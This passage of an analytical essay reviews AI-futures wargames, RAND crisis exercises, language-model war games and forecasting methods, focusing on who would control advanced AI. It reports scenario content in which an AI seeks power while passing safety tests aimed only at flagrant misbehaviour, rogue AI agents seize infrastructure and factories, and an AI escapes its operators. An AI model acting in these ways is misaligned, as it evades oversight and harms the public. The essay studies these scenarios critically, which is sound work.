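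The AI in the second game sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies missed this in their safety tests because they mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Once AI was very persuasive, everyone who mattered needed an AI adviser, and the participant warns that people under an AI's influence can rewrite the rules it is supposed to follow. During a power struggle at an American laboratory, it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. Most of the written worlds are less concrete about whose instructions AI follows.

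Two games can show that an outcome is possible under the rules. In the second game, a worried and competent great power did not save humanity, so caution by one government is not always enough under these rules. The games also suggest that bargaining power is the reason, and people can examine that explanation without playing.

The two games can't show how often either result would occur. If humans had an even chance in both versions, this pair of results would occur a quarter of the time by luck. The games may also have differed in ways other than which government was cautious, since dice determine the AI's goals and a different group of people might play China differently. Kokotajlo thought China could have been bolder, although the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time. Replaying the second version with an earlier start would test whether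 China lacked leverage or only lacked time.

### Tsunami and the choice of players

RAND's game Tsunami is about relations between states. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), the game explores how national leaders make decisions as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. RAND draws lessons from it about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

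This focus suits the question of whether AGI shifts power from one state to another, but it suits other questions about control less well. A company that gradually becomes more powerful than its government will appear in a game about national leaders only if somebody plays the company or the facilitator brings it in. In RAND's Day After exercises, by contrast, the players form a single committee advising the American government (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). They can disagree about what to do, but they aren't competing to control the AI.

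### Language models as players

A game with human players takes hours and needs people who are hard to assemble, so running 43 games took nearly four years. Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours.

Some projects mix AI players with people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a system in which people play open-ended war games alongside or against characters run by language models. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about an Arctic crisis that the National Security Institute ran with NATO defence attachés in November 2025 to assess whether an AI adversary could credibly behave like a state.

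Others use no human players. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, four AI companies compete for computing power, capital and influence. Each company's own model plays that company, so Claude plays Anthropic and Gemini plays Google DeepMind. A jury evaluates their behaviour and updates the world each turn. The casting is clever but doubtful, because companies train their models to help customers, not to decide as their boards would under pressure from investors.

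A small change in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In 2026 the defence website War on the Rocks published an account of three games between language models playing Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first game, the two sides avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The players set their own aims in both games. In the third, the experimenters gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear launches soon followed.

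Earlier research by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. Other writers blamed this kind of escalation on training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. The experimenters suggest that the objective is responsible instead, but admit that a few runs of each game can't settle the question. Their games also differed from Payne's, in which players had specified goals and chose moves from a menu instead of writing their own.

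Still, the different set-up very probably changed the result, even with so few runs. If the true rate of nuclear use in their first game had been 95 per cent, the chance of three runs without it would have been one in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Nobody can yet say which part of the set-up made the difference, and the same question applies to games about AI. Intelligence Rising gives its teams conditions for winning, and teams that had to write their own aims might race less.

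More runs make the result more precise but don't remove a model's bias, because every copy of the model shares it. War on the Rocks compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Human players' biases differ from person to person, so some of them cancel out. To detect a model's bias, researchers need to compare the model with other models and with sources that aren't models.

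### What ten games can rule out

Suppose a team plays a game ten times and the public never ends up in control. If the public ends up in control in a share p of all games, and the games are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10. With p at 10 per cent, the chance is about 35 per cent, so the result would be unremarkable. With p at about 26 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

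This 26 per cent is a one-sided 95 per cent bound. If the true share were any higher, the chance of ten games in a row without the outcome would be below 5 per cent. An outcome that nobody saw in ten games could therefore still occur in up to about a quarter of such games. After two games the bound is 78 per cent, which rules out very little. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 games.

The same calculation applies to the teams that never delayed deployment. If the 43 games were independent, the bound would be about 7 per cent, or slightly more because the facilitator didn't offer the choice in every game. But the games shared three facilitators. If the outcome depended only on who was facilitating, the 43 games would amount to three observations, and the bound would rise to 63 per cent. The right bound is presumably somewhere in between. Results broken down by facilitator would help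 to narrow it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't provide them.

All these percentages describe only the game. If the rules give the public no effective move, the public will never take control, however many games are played. More games will shrink the upper bound on its chance of doing so almost to zero, but they won't show what a real public could do. To learn whether the result depends on that rule, the designers would have to give the public a team with the power to strike or withhold taxes, and play again.

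## Crisis exercises and their use in policy planning

The players in RAND's Day After exercises are all on the same side, unlike the rival teams in Intelligence Rising. They act as senior officials in a crisis. They work out what has happened, recommend a response, and then discuss what the government should have prepared. The result is a list of preparations, which a planner can use more directly than a story about who won.

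The method is older than the current interest in AGI. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a conflict between Iran and the United States, with Saudi Arabia under threat. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months with senior people from government and industry, revising it as it went.

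The AGI exercises belong to a series called Infinite Potential. Each scenario has to be both an acute crisis and a "signpost" on the way to a future transformed by AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they chose crises because they think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the United States to deal with mainly in advance, so policy will more likely develop through incidents that demand a response. A government can still prepare its options before such incidents occur.

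That seems realistic, but it limits the method to dangers that arrive on a particular day. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control in which no single event prompts an emergency meeting.

### Robot Insurgency from briefing to recommendation

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in emergencies, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

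An expert briefs the participants on a huge cyberattack that has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, the players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating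 data centres that might be compromised.

The second briefing comes a week later in the story. The attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows what they want. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also wanted to work with China, and thought it would have helped to have a back channel about rogue AI already in place. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response.

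The players recommended capabilities they had lacked during the exercise. They wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly and trace its owner. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to shut down particular kinds of machine without shutting down all machines.

The last request is the most informative about control. The players were acting as some of the most powerful officials in the United States, yet they doubted that they could switch the machines off. Companies own the robots and vehicles, and may have imported many of them. Most AI talent is in the private sector, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. The players had a good answer to the first of the five questions, on legal authority, but a poor one to the fourth, on who can stop the AI.

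Shutdown switches would improve that answer, but they would also create a new kind of control. A government that can disable any car or robot has power over its citizens as well as over rogue AI, and so does anyone who steals the means to do it. In two of the runs, players raised security and civil rights when they discussed how to introduce such switches. During an attack, though, the danger of having no switch is much easier to see than the danger of its misuse.

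### What the wish lists show

Any exercise that asks players what they lacked will produce a list. The proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better biological surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. These may all be good ideas, but the players didn't have to fund them, and the exercise doesn't show which would have helped most.

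The finding about attribution also comes partly from the design. The first Robot Insurgency briefing withholds the attacker's identity and invites the players to consider who it was, so unsurprisingly all four groups found the question crucial. The groups added the reason that the best responses to different attackers rule each other out, which anyone can check without playing the game.

The players also could not find out whether their advice would have worked, because RAND wrote both turns beforehand and the AI agents spread no matter what the committee recommends in the first. RAND's Rich Girven compares the exercises to the feedback that keeps a machine under control, and says they bring "structured feedback" into a speculative area of policy. But unlike a thermostat, which measures the actual temperature of a room, a Day After exercise measures what the players think would happen.

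Smith and colleagues propose a better test for future runs, in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If groups that could identify the attacker quickly chose much the same response as groups that couldn't, that ability would be worth less than the players had assumed. The comparison would need more than four runs and a scenario that stayed the same throughout, whereas the team made small changes to Robot Insurgency as it went along.

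### Who plays and who pays

The four runs had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth had worked in government. The agreement about attribution among such different groups is mildly reassuring, although they all had essentially the same briefing.

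RAND looked for officials whose agencies dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added people recommended by invitees and its own experts. It also invited policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. People recruited this way probably take a rogue AI more seriously than the average cabinet member would.

RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and from gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but they could still affect which dangers get studied by paying for some projects and not others.

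### Counting the games

RAND has since published findings from several larger sets of games.

| Set | Games | Dates | What was played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and one about energy and geopolitics in Korea |
| Economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Two scenarios: Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
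| European | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or with European scenarios |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | One scenario |

The sets add up to 76 games, but some games probably appear in more than one set. RAND includes the Business and Civil Society scenario in the loss-of-control set, but it also belongs to the economic set, which covers all of the same months. A European Energy game could also be one of the 17 games RAND describes as European.

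The scenario names put a lower limit on the total. The loss-of-control set must contain at least one game for each of its four other scenarios, so it can share at most 22 games with the economic set, and the two sets together contain at least 30 different games. All 17 European games could be among those 30, but the seven Societal Warfare games can't be, because neither set includes that scenario. The four sets therefore contain between 37 and 76 different games, and treating them as 76 separate pieces of evidence may count many games more than once.

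The wargame Cyber Surprise presents a possible loss of control over AI as a government might see it. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of six sessions, American intelligence discovers that a Chinese AI system is repairing the software flaws the United States uses to spy on Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications. They may come from China, an AI system that has escaped its operators, or somebody else. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, and some suggested stealing the model.

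This readiness to escalate is worrying, but the players faced no retaliation in the game, because they were all advising the American president and nobody played China. A version with a Chinese team would show whether players stayed as bold when their opponents could retaliate.

### Companies that rival governments

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* has the clearest finding about who might hold control. Players in its games repeatedly worried that a few companies with transformative AI could resist oversight, capture the political process and become rich enough to destabilise democracy. The games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from government, business, civil society and research in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the concern extended beyond American security officials.

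It is still the opinion of players who had just spent two hours on a crisis caused by AI, and "repeatedly" does not give a count. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the 26 games before people reviewed the result, and such a summary can easily obscure how many players disagreed. The four Robot Insurgency runs are smaller, but Smith and colleagues usually say whether a point came up in one run, two or all of them.

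Players of Intelligence Rising had tended to reject the idea that a single company could take control of the future. The two groups don't strictly contradict each other, since a few companies might manage what one could not. But the difference suggests that players' beliefs about corporate power depend on who they are and what they have just seen in the game. Cases where a regulator gave an AI company an order it didn't like would be better evidence of whether companies are gaining power relative to governments.

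The players also warned that if output grows while employment falls, income tax revenue will shrink just as people need more public spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that an economy of 100 pays 60 in wages, taxed at 25 per cent, and 40 in profits, taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 15 from wages and 6 from profits, for a total of 21. AI then raises output to 130, but wages fall to 39 and profits rise to 91. Wage taxes now bring in 9.75 and profit taxes 13.65, for a total of 23.4. Revenue from wages has fallen, as the players warned, but total revenue has risen. As a share of the economy, it has dropped from 21 to 18 per cent, which may be too little if millions of people have lost their jobs. The government also now depends mainly on taxing profits, which gives companies that can move their profits abroad more leverage over it. This would explain why RAND recommends international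 coordination on taxing AI.

Other claims are worded as findings even though the exercise could not have established them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then attacks AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. *Infinite Potential* says they "found" that hostile propaganda succeeds because its targets already distrust the government and AI companies. That may be true, but the game included no members of the public for the propaganda to persuade. The players were explaining an event that had been written into the scenario.

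*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 serving senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. To act against the company, ministers would have to admit their own failure and damage a national asset. They also have to rely on the company's assessment of the risks.

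In "The agent economy", a European supplier saved the European Commission from American blackmail. But FlowGPT shows that a government may find it hard to restrain a supplier it has paid to create. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, with few safeguards, and the government loses even the leverage it had over FlowGPT's maker.

### Starting from a good future

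RAND has also tried backcasting, in a one-day workshop it held with the Long Run Institute in Washington in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, which RAND's Pardee Center funded. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the institute.

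Participants worked in two groups, each with a desirable world set in 2045. In Rising Choir, an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people, who use it to decide everything from where to put a drinking fountain to what goes into a treaty. In The Singularis, people with AI implants live happily alongside people without them, and AI systems allocate resources. Each group was asked to imagine that it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how its world came about, and a journalist interviewed them about the book.

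Both groups spent much of the morning questioning the worlds they had been given. The Rising Choir group doubted that AI would make the world economy 20 times larger by 2045, which would require growth of about 15 per cent a year. It also asked how a tool like V.O.I.C.E. could emerge without an owner, since TikTok, which already shapes public opinion, belongs to a single organisation. The Singularis group asked who would decide which people could have implants, and what to do about implants that made someone a better criminal.

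Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that came with technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. In the afternoon, the groups talked more about institutions and regulation. Lempert and colleagues think the history broadened the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate this, and a second session often ranges more widely than the first anyway. They suggest comparing workshops with and without the history.

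By the end, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power and doubted that the government could regulate it. Players in the economic games had the same worry, but here it came a few hours after a talk on monopolies. The talk can't fully explain it, because the Rising Choir group had already complained in the morning that large companies monopolise AI tools.

The two methods led to different remedies. Players in a crisis exercise want things that help a government act within a week, such as switches, backups and secure telephones. The workshop's participants discussed new approaches to antitrust law, the shortage of technical experts outside the largest companies, and international cooperation. Such measures take years but could change who has power before a crisis begins. A planner who used only crisis exercises would probably neglect them. Backcasting has the opposite weakness,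 since participants start from a good ending and have less reason to ask what happens if the electricity fails. Neither method tests whether a policy would work across several worlds.

### Companies rehearse the aftermath

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 9 October 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The first briefing in Robot Insurgency describes a similar attack, but officials there discuss how to stop it, while the companies are planning how to get through the reaction.

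Their planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expect obstacles, because Congress understands AI poorly, the economy depends on building data centres, and anyone can already download powerful open models. According to Curi, the planners focus on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

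OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the rest comes from people Axios does not name.

If the account is right, the companies agree with RAND that a crisis will probably decide AI policy. It would then matter a great deal who has a draft law ready, because congressional staff with a week to write one may well start from a text somebody hands them. Shell used its crisis scenario in a similar way, to discourage the British government from nationalising or interfering. AI companies know things Congress needs to know, and RAND's players wanted partnerships with them, but the companies also have an interest in keeping ownership of their models after the crisis.

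### Evidence of influence on policy

So far, the researchers have produced recommendations but haven't shown that governments acted on them. Smith and colleagues name no decision, official document or budget that resulted from Robot Insurgency, and the next steps they list are further exercises and analysis. Shamir and colleagues list priorities that the European officials identified, such as agreeing in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. The Future of Life Institute credits its 2019 worldbuilding event with several policy initiatives, but that is the institute's own account.

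Some of the recommendations are specific enough to check in a few years. RAND wants the United States to monitor the labour market in real time and to authorise emergency spending that starts automatically once job losses pass a set level. RAND also wants clear leaders for the response to hostile campaigns that cross state lines.

Even if a government adopts one of these measures, the exercise may not be the reason. Curi mentions a bipartisan proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI. All four Robot Insurgency groups had wanted a way to shut down dangerous machines, but legislators could easily have thought of such an obvious idea without RAND. The players were also mainly concerned with the robots, vehicles and equipment that AI might take over, whereas the proposal covers the AI systems themselves. To credit the exercise, we would need a document that cites it, or an official who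 can say what the plan was before and why it changed.

Officials could apply the lessons at work. Some of the Robot Insurgency players were current civil servants who make policy for their agencies, and between 45 and 60 senior officials took part in the three European sessions. Someone who has just spent two hours unable to find out which power stations to disconnect might well ask their agency who keeps the list. Governments usually keep crisis plans secret, so outsiders might not hear about such changes. An agency could help by comparing its plans from before an exercise and a year after it, then telling the organisers what changed and why, even if it can't publish either plan.

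## What scenarios add to quantitative models

A government with a list of recommendations from a crisis exercise must still decide which to fund. That depends partly on how likely each danger is, and the exercises don't provide probabilities. Trend fits, economic models and forecasting platforms do produce numbers, so a planner might reasonably ask what scenarios can add.

### What the numbers leave open

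A trend fit extends past measurements into the future. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows tenfold in about 13 months, and anyone can check next year whether it did. Avin notes that people can largely agree on the past measurements, but that feedback and sudden jumps make them hard to extrapolate.

The AI Futures Project estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Within three months of the group publishing its latest model, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The estimate covers roughly when a company could do without its programmers, but not whether the AI would then take orders from the chief executive, the board or a government. And if a government took over the leading laboratory and classified its models, outsiders would have no new test scores with which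 to update the forecast.

Forecasting platforms collect many people's probabilities on questions that somebody will later settle. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of such questions, gave a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development in 2030, and 25 per cent for 2035. Forecasters can work with that question because a judge can tell whether a treaty exists. Other questions about power are vaguer, such as whether the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The collection gave that a 78 per cent chance, but somebody would have to decide what "insufficient" means. It also gave a 2 per cent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The other 98 per cent would include a world where AI systems keep people in comfortable reserves, as in "Loss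 of control".

Knowing who is ahead in AI may not show who is in control. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists a 23 per cent chance that China achieves AGI first, but "China" could mean the government or a company that the government struggles to direct.

Numerical forecasts may also be less reliable than they look. A review on Open Philanthropy's website found that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a tournament on AI progress, and did worse there than on its other numerical questions. Most of those forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the result is old, but it is a reason to ask for a track record on AI specifically.

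### GATE's benevolent planner

An economic model can include feedback that a simple trend fit leaves out. The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how AI automation affects the world economy. In GATE, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which allow larger training runs. Larger runs automate more tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. This loop slows because building quickly is expensive and because AI can't yet do some tasks.

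The results depend heavily on assumptions about how training leads to automation. Over a certain range, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in the largest training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI automates 10 per cent of tasks at the start of the range and all of them once a run reaches 10^36 operations. If the range covers six factors of ten, it starts at 10^30, so a run of 10^33 operations is halfway along and automates 55 per cent of tasks. If the range covers only three, the same run is at the start and automates 10 per cent. The user chooses the width of the range with little evidence to guide the choice.

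GATE also can't be used to predict whether full automation will happen, because its true automation curve always reaches 100 per cent eventually, even if users make the model's investors unsure that it will.

Despite these limits, GATE is useful for checking an imagined world's economy. Participants in RAND's 2024 backcasting workshop doubted that the world economy could grow twentyfold by 2045. A similar group could now use GATE to find out which assumptions would produce such growth. The model leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, so its figures may be too low.

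GATE assumes who holds control. A single benevolent planner decides how much society saves and invests, in order to maximise the consumption of a representative household. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, and acknowledges that it is a significant limitation. The choice is sensible for studying growth, but with only one decision-maker, GATE can't represent a firm withholding an AI model to gain power over its customers, or a government seizing one. It also doesn't calculate wages or prices, so it can't show a fall in labour's share of income, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people lose influence.

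Users of some quantitative models can cap the size of training runs and see how much this delays automation. In reality, somebody has to enforce the cap, companies may evade it, and a government may exempt its own laboratory. A scenario writer has to say who enforces the cap and when enforcement breaks down. A modeller can then lift the cap in that year.

Energy and climate researchers already combine stories with models. The Centre for Future Generations drew on two examples. Shell's 2025 energy security scenarios present a quantitative model of the energy system through narratives, and the pathways used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pair accounts of how the world develops with quantitative projections.

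### How events depend on one another

Suppose forecasters assign a probability of 0.5 to one firm having a clear lead in AI and 0.5 to the state taking over the leading project. These two numbers don't determine the chance that both happen. If the state takes over only when several firms are level, that chance is 0. If it takes over exactly when one firm has a clear lead, the chance is 0.5. Any value in between is also possible. Multiplying the two forecasts gives 0.25, which is right only if the two events are independent.

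A scenario can supply a reason why one firm's lead would make a government takeover more or less likely. In one story, a firm's growing lead alarms the generals, who find a takeover easy because they have only one company to seize and one set of data centres to guard. In another, officials trust a dominant firm that already works for them, and step in only when a close race makes several firms careless. The stories can't show which link is stronger, but they do show forecasters that they need to estimate the probability of a takeover given that one firm leads. If that estimate is 0.7 and the probability that one firm leads is 0.5, the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the other combinations follow.

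| | State takes over | State does not take over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm leads | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| No single firm leads | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Someone worried about corporate power would look at the probability that one firm leads and remains outside state control. That probability is 0.15 here, but it would be 0.25 if the events were independent, even with the same forecast for each event on its own.

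A conditional forecast can show that two events tend to occur together without showing that one causes the other. A military crisis, for example, might lead a government both to fund one firm heavily and to take it over. In the table, a takeover has a probability of only 0.3 when no single firm leads, but breaking up the leading firm during such a crisis might not lower the probability that far, because the crisis would continue. A planner needs a story that explains why the events occur together before using the table to choose a policy.

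The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of questions. The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers, so a full account of their likelihood takes 511 probabilities (the last follows because they must add up to 1). Forecasting each question separately provides only nine. Estimating the other 502 is impractical, so forecasters have to choose the links that matter most. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* suggests grouping events into variables, such as AI capabilities and AI incidents, and thinking about how those variables affect one another. Scenario writers already have to do much of this to explain why one event follows another.

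### Turning a world into questions

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, part of its Existential Hope programme, pairs two worldbuilding scenarios that run to 2035 with forecasting questions about milestones in each, published with Metaculus. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers developed the scenarios from expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. In "Tool AI", people get many of the benefits expected of AGI from controllable systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration), progress comes from many local and cooperative projects, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people. The institute describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

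To make a world testable, its author first picks out an early event that matters to it. In Tool AI, for example, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. A commenter on the launch post thought this very important, because people without wages could still have income and influence as owners.

The scenario's author then writes a question that an outsider could settle. An invented example is "Before 1 January 2030, will any national government pay a dividend to at least a million residents from a public fund with at least half its assets in AI companies, data centres or robots?" A judge could answer this from published accounts, whereas "Will countries share the gains from AI?" is too vague.

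Next, forecasters estimate how likely a "yes" is in this kind of world and in others. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that most AI systems in 2035 will be tools of this sort. They put the chance that the fund will exist by 2030 at 30 per cent if that happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a "yes" is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

A "yes" answer raises the probability of a tool-based future from 20 to 43 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.14), and a "no" lowers it to 16 per cent (0.14 ÷ 0.86). If other worlds were just as likely to have such a fund, neither answer would change this probability.

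Sometimes the author also has to revise the world. Well-off communities in the d/acc world have backup power that lasts for days, but the same commenter pointed out that batteries are still prohibitively expensive for storing that much electricity. Forecasters could predict the price of storage in 2030. If it stayed high, the author would need another source of backup power or would have to accept that these communities still depend on the central grid and whoever controls it.

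The commenter also noted that nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term, but only one of 39 people in the commenter's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. Foresight Institute replied that most people saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to locking it in forever. A forecasting question about restrictions on agents would therefore have to specify how long the restrictions must last.

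The project's $5,000 prize was for the best comments on the questions, not the most accurate forecasts. This is a reasonable way to collect arguments, but someone can write a thoughtful comment and still forecast poorly. The prize ended in November 2025, while the questions stay open until 2030. The worlds they are supposed to test are set in 2035.

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop called AI Pathways. Their teams wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked experts what might push the world towards each, and ranked the answers. They then matched the top twenty or so with possible policies and wrote forecasting questions. They counted a developer as leading if its largest training run was within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI. According to Metaculus, the median estimate of the probability that there would be more than ten such developers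 in 2030 was 51 or 68 per cent, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered a typical question, so the 17-point difference is a rough guide to the policy's effect. The count is also an incomplete measure of control, since all of those developers might answer to one government.

One of the workshop's stories shows why some early events are better tests than others. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and OpenAI did release a model of that name that August. The story also has China still without a model as good as GPT-4 when the world agrees to a pause, some time after 2026, but Chinese developers had matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024. The wrong prediction matters more than the correct one because the story depends on China accepting an American-led treaty to keep its access to computing hardware. If China can already build strong models, it may ask for much more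 in return.

### When both sides accept the test

People who disagree about AI could try to agree on test questions and wait for the answers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group, all of them experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The "skeptical" group, mostly people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together, the groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

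Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of 20. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) discusses the limits of this kind of collaboration.

In an invented example, two people accept the same test and still disagree afterwards. One starts at 20 per cent and would move to 24 after a "yes" or 18 after a "no". The other starts at 0.12 per cent and would move to 0.3 or 0.1. A "yes" raises both estimates but widens the gap to 23.7 points, while a "no" narrows it to 17.9. The answers to some questions would not change a person's estimate at all. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives the example of Eve, who thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of AI doom and a 15 per cent chance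 of a deadly cyberattack before 2030. Her estimate of doom stays at 3 per cent whether or not the attack happens, so asking about the attack is no use for testing it.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. Much of their disagreement seems to be about how soon AI might do great harm and what form it would take, and events before 2030 may provide little evidence about either. If each group wrote out what it expects after 2030, readers might see more clearly where the two disagree, but they still wouldn't know which was right.

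### The argument over scoring

Forecasters object that people who write stories without probabilities can't learn from their mistakes, because nobody scores them. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments funded by the research arm of American intelligence. The team used the scores to compare methods and found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. With these methods, lay people could be 30 per cent more accurate than professional analysts, even when the analysts had classified information. Among forecasters' behaviours, frequent updating was the best predictor of accuracy, and an author who publishes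 a scenario and never returns to it gets no practice at updating or being scored.

Stating probabilities as numbers also prevents misunderstandings. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He allegedly took this to mean better odds. A reader can make the same mistake when a scenario's author calls a corporate coup "quite possible".

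Scenario planners can reply that scoring limits attention to questions that resolve soon. One tournament question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as Russia's president in 2012. Forecasters knew what the office was and how people came to hold it, and they learned the answer within months. Skill at such questions is much weaker evidence of skill at predicting who will control AI in 2045. If prizes and reputations depend on scores, forecasters may also neglect slow changes that never produce a clear "yes" or "no".

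This justifies writing scenarios about distant futures, but it doesn't justify leaving their early years unscored. *AI 2027* graded its own first year, and other scenarios could do the same. Feedback on the links between events will come more slowly, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition occurs. If an author makes 50 such forecasts, each depending on an event with a 10 per cent chance, only about five will ever be scored.

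Good forecasters use scenarios too. The Good Judgment Project's training told people to imagine possible futures, draw decision trees, and look for comparable past cases. But these were parts of a larger program, so the project's success doesn't show that imagining futures made anyone more accurate.

### Choosing a policy across several worlds

The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* is meant to help officials develop policies that are resilient to risks. Officials may still have to choose between a policy that is tolerable in every scenario and one that is excellent in one scenario but bad in the rest.

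Suppose a European country can either spread its AI contracts over several suppliers (option A) or sign an exclusive deal with the leading American firm (option B). The invented scores below show how well each option works in three worlds.

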